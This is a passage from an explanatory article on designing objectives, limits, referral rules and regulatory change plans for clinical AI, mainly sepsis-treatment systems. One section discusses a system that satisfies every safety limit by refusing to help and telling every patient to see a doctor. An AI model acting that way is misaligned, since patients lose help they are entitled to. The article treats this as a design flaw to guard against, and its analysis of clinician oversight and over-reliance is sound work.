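| Light | 19.7 | 94.7% |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83.3% |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49.4% |

The policy that scored 66 used strict pruning, which half the time ruled out the dose that the doctor gave. Either the doctors were often wrong or the pruning removed good treatments, and the records can't show which.

The second possibility is a concern because aggressive treatment is associated with high organ failure scores in hospital records. Pruning treatment options based on those scores could remove high doses for the patients who need them, and optimizing for survival afterwards could not restore those options. Moderate pruning mostly removed extreme doses and odd combinations, but either a sensible safety rule or this bias would produce that result.

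### Offering several near-equal treatments

Another way to leave room for what the objective omits is to recommend every treatment that is nearly as good as the best. A clinician can then choose between them using the patient's preferences, side effects or cost. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, trained a sepsis system to do this. Its recommendations had to satisfy

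$$V^{\pi}(s) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)$$

where V* is the value of the best policy and ζ is the margin, such as 5%. V^π assumes that the clinician picks the worst treatment on the list at every step.

That assumption is necessary because small losses compound. If the system listed every treatment within 5% of the best and assumed perfect choices afterwards, a clinician could lose 5% at each of 14 steps and end up with 0.95^14, or about 49%, of the best value.

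With a 5% margin, the system gave more than one option in half of the patient states. Following its lists instead of its single best policy would reduce the value of care by an estimated 8% by one method and 3% by another. That is a modest loss in return for choice, though both figures come from old records and have the usual weaknesses of such estimates.

The margin is also a trade-off between lives and flexibility, and its size depends on how the designer scored survival and death. Tang and colleagues used +100 for survival and −100 for death. For a patient with a 60% chance of survival, the value is 20, so a 5% margin allows a loss of 1 point, or half a percentage point of survival. If death had scored 0, the value would be 60 and the same margin would allow a loss of three percentage points. Ignoring discounting, both scoring schemes would give the same best policy but different lists.

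Sometimes the system rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equal to doing nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference. Alternatively, the records may have contained too few similar patients to tell the options apart. Either way, a list that includes both extremes gives a doctor very little help in choosing between them, a decision that a better objective would inform.

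*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which a person can choose only from the set the AI provides. This prevents some human mistakes but also stops the clinician from rejecting the whole set.

### Checking a policy against stated limits

Testing a policy on sample patients can miss a rare violation. *Model checking* uses a mathematical model of how patients change to calculate the exact probability that a policy will ever reach a given condition. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied it to a public sepsis benchmark with 717 states and 25 treatments, built from about 17,000 patient records.

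Across all possible policies in the benchmark, survival ranges from 63.3% to 87.5%. No policy can keep the chance of reaching a state of low blood pressure below 52.7%, so a limit of 40% would be impossible to meet. A designer would benefit from knowing this before training.

Gross then trained a neural network that reached the 87.5% maximum. He also tested which inputs the network used, a step an ordinary evaluation would have left out, and found that the fluid dose from the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. He concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which could fail in a hospital where doses follow a different pattern. A less worrying explanation is that the last dose is a convenient way to tell the benchmark's few hundred states apart. Both explanations are reasons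 not to expect the policy to work on real patients.

During training, a *shield* checked each action and replaced any it did not allow. Shields can enforce safety rules independent of the objective, but this one allowed only the treatments that maximized survival in the model. It therefore enforced the objective again and would not have caught anything the objective left out.

The calculated probabilities are exact only for the model. If the model contains a treatment that wrongly appears to cure everyone, as GYMIC did, model checking will wrongly rate it as safe. The benchmark's records date from 2001 to 2012, and Gross stresses that nobody should use it to guide care. The method also needs a fixed list of actions and a manageable number of states. A dosing program may have those, but a general system that talks to patients in ordinary language does not, so model checking could check only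 parts of such a system.

### Handing the decision to a clinician

A system can refer a case to a clinician when its confidence is low, the patient is unusual, the treatment is dangerous or two rules conflict. Deciding when to refer is itself a trade-off. Let *q* be the chance that the system is wrong, *q_d* the chance that the doctor would be wrong, L the harm of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of referring, including the delay. Referring is better when

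$$q > q_d + \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an objective function deducts 50 points for a wrong decision and 1 for a referral, and the doctor is wrong 5% of the time. The system should refer whenever its own chance of error is above 7%. At night, an overstretched doctor might be wrong 15% of the time and the deduction for a referral might be 5 points, which would raise the threshold to 25%. A rule such as "refer when less than 90% sure" still depends on these judgements, and it applies the same threshold to an acne cream and an anticoagulant.

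The rule also fails if the system's confidence doesn't reflect how likely it is to be wrong. Decision2Care, for example, made some of its mistakes with high confidence, and those cases would not have triggered a referral.

Referral then protects the patient only if the clinician catches the system's errors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in a small randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and half of them received advice with planted errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Real systems are probably wrong less than half the time, but rarer errors may be even harder to notice.

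Clinicians can also trust a system too little. At Penda Health's clinics, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red warnings that experts reviewed, though the experts thought most of the advice was sound. But the 91% agreement between Utah's physicians and Doctronic could mean either that the recommendations were good or that the physicians didn't look closely. Deliberately adding some wrong recommendations to the queue would help show whether physicians were checking them.

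Over-reliance can make a referral worse than having no AI. Suppose the system's suggestion is wrong in 20% of the cases it refers, and a doctor working alone would be wrong in 10% of them. If the doctor sees the suggestion first and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, at least 12% of the patients get the wrong treatment. Showing the suggestion only after the doctor has decided might prevent this, but it would take more of the doctor's time, which is part of *c*.

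### When rules conflict or forbid too much

Rules can conflict, as with the woman who has possible sepsis and heart failure. One rule might require at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram in sepsis, and another might forbid large volumes of fluid in heart failure. If both are strict, the system has no permitted action. It could refer her to a doctor, but she also needs treatment while she waits. A designer could rank the rules in advance, but few doctors would accept a strict ranking for fluid, because even a tiny breach of the higher rule would outweigh any benefit from following the lower one.

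Rules that limit treatment often need exceptions. About one in ten American patients has a penicillin allergy on record, but most of them could take penicillin safely because their original reaction was mild, their allergy has faded, or they never had one. A rule against giving penicillin to anyone with a recorded allergy would put many people on worse antibiotics. Penicillin is also the only recommended treatment for syphilis in pregnancy, so doctors give it even to women with a real allergy, after building up their tolerance.

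Defenders of limits can reply that a constraint on the AI need not bind the doctor. The system could refuse to prescribe penicillin but let a clinician override the refusal by recording a reason. That seems right for most contraindications. It works best when there are few strict rules, since clinicians who constantly have to override the system will probably stop reading its reasons for refusing.

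The most serious objection is that a system can satisfy every limit by doing nothing. If it answers every question with advice to see a doctor, it never prescribes a dangerous drug, but it gives patients little help. The constrained form discourages this because the system must still maximize its return within the limits, and refusing everyone produces a low return. But the return then has to measure how much the system helps patients, which brings back the problem of writing an objective.

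Designers could add limits on inaction, such as requiring that at least 95% of patients with probable sepsis get an antibiotic within an hour. But each new limit makes conflicts between limits more likely, and enough limits would amount to a detailed objective. Limits can make a flawed objective much less dangerous, but a system still needs an objective to be useful.

### Changing the objective after approval

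Limits and objectives both need revision as medicine changes, but in the United States manufacturers can't always revise them freely. They must submit a new notification to FDA before significantly changing the design or intended use of a device already on sale. For AI, manufacturers can agree on some changes with the agency in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, described in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. If FDA accepts the plan when it authorizes the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

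Whether such a plan could include a new objective probably depends on how much the objective changes what the device does. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance on change plans for all medical devices required every planned change to keep the device within its intended use, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. The law firm WSGR notes that the draft generally excluded major changes to intended use, such as those that need new clinical data or add a new group of patients.

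By that standard, a manufacturer could probably plan to adjust the weight on lactate in a sepsis tool within a stated range, with a test that each new version must pass. Replacing a blood pressure target with 90-day survival would be much harder to fit into a plan. The label might still read "recommends fluid doses in sepsis", but the tool could recommend very different doses, and the manufacturer would probably need new clinical data to show they were safe.

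Smaller changes to a penalty are harder to classify. A manufacturer could describe lowering the penalty for bleeding as routine retraining, even though the change might cause more bleeds. If the plan stated a maximum rate of serious bleeding, the manufacturer could adjust the penalty as needed, and the agency could check whether each new version exceeded it.
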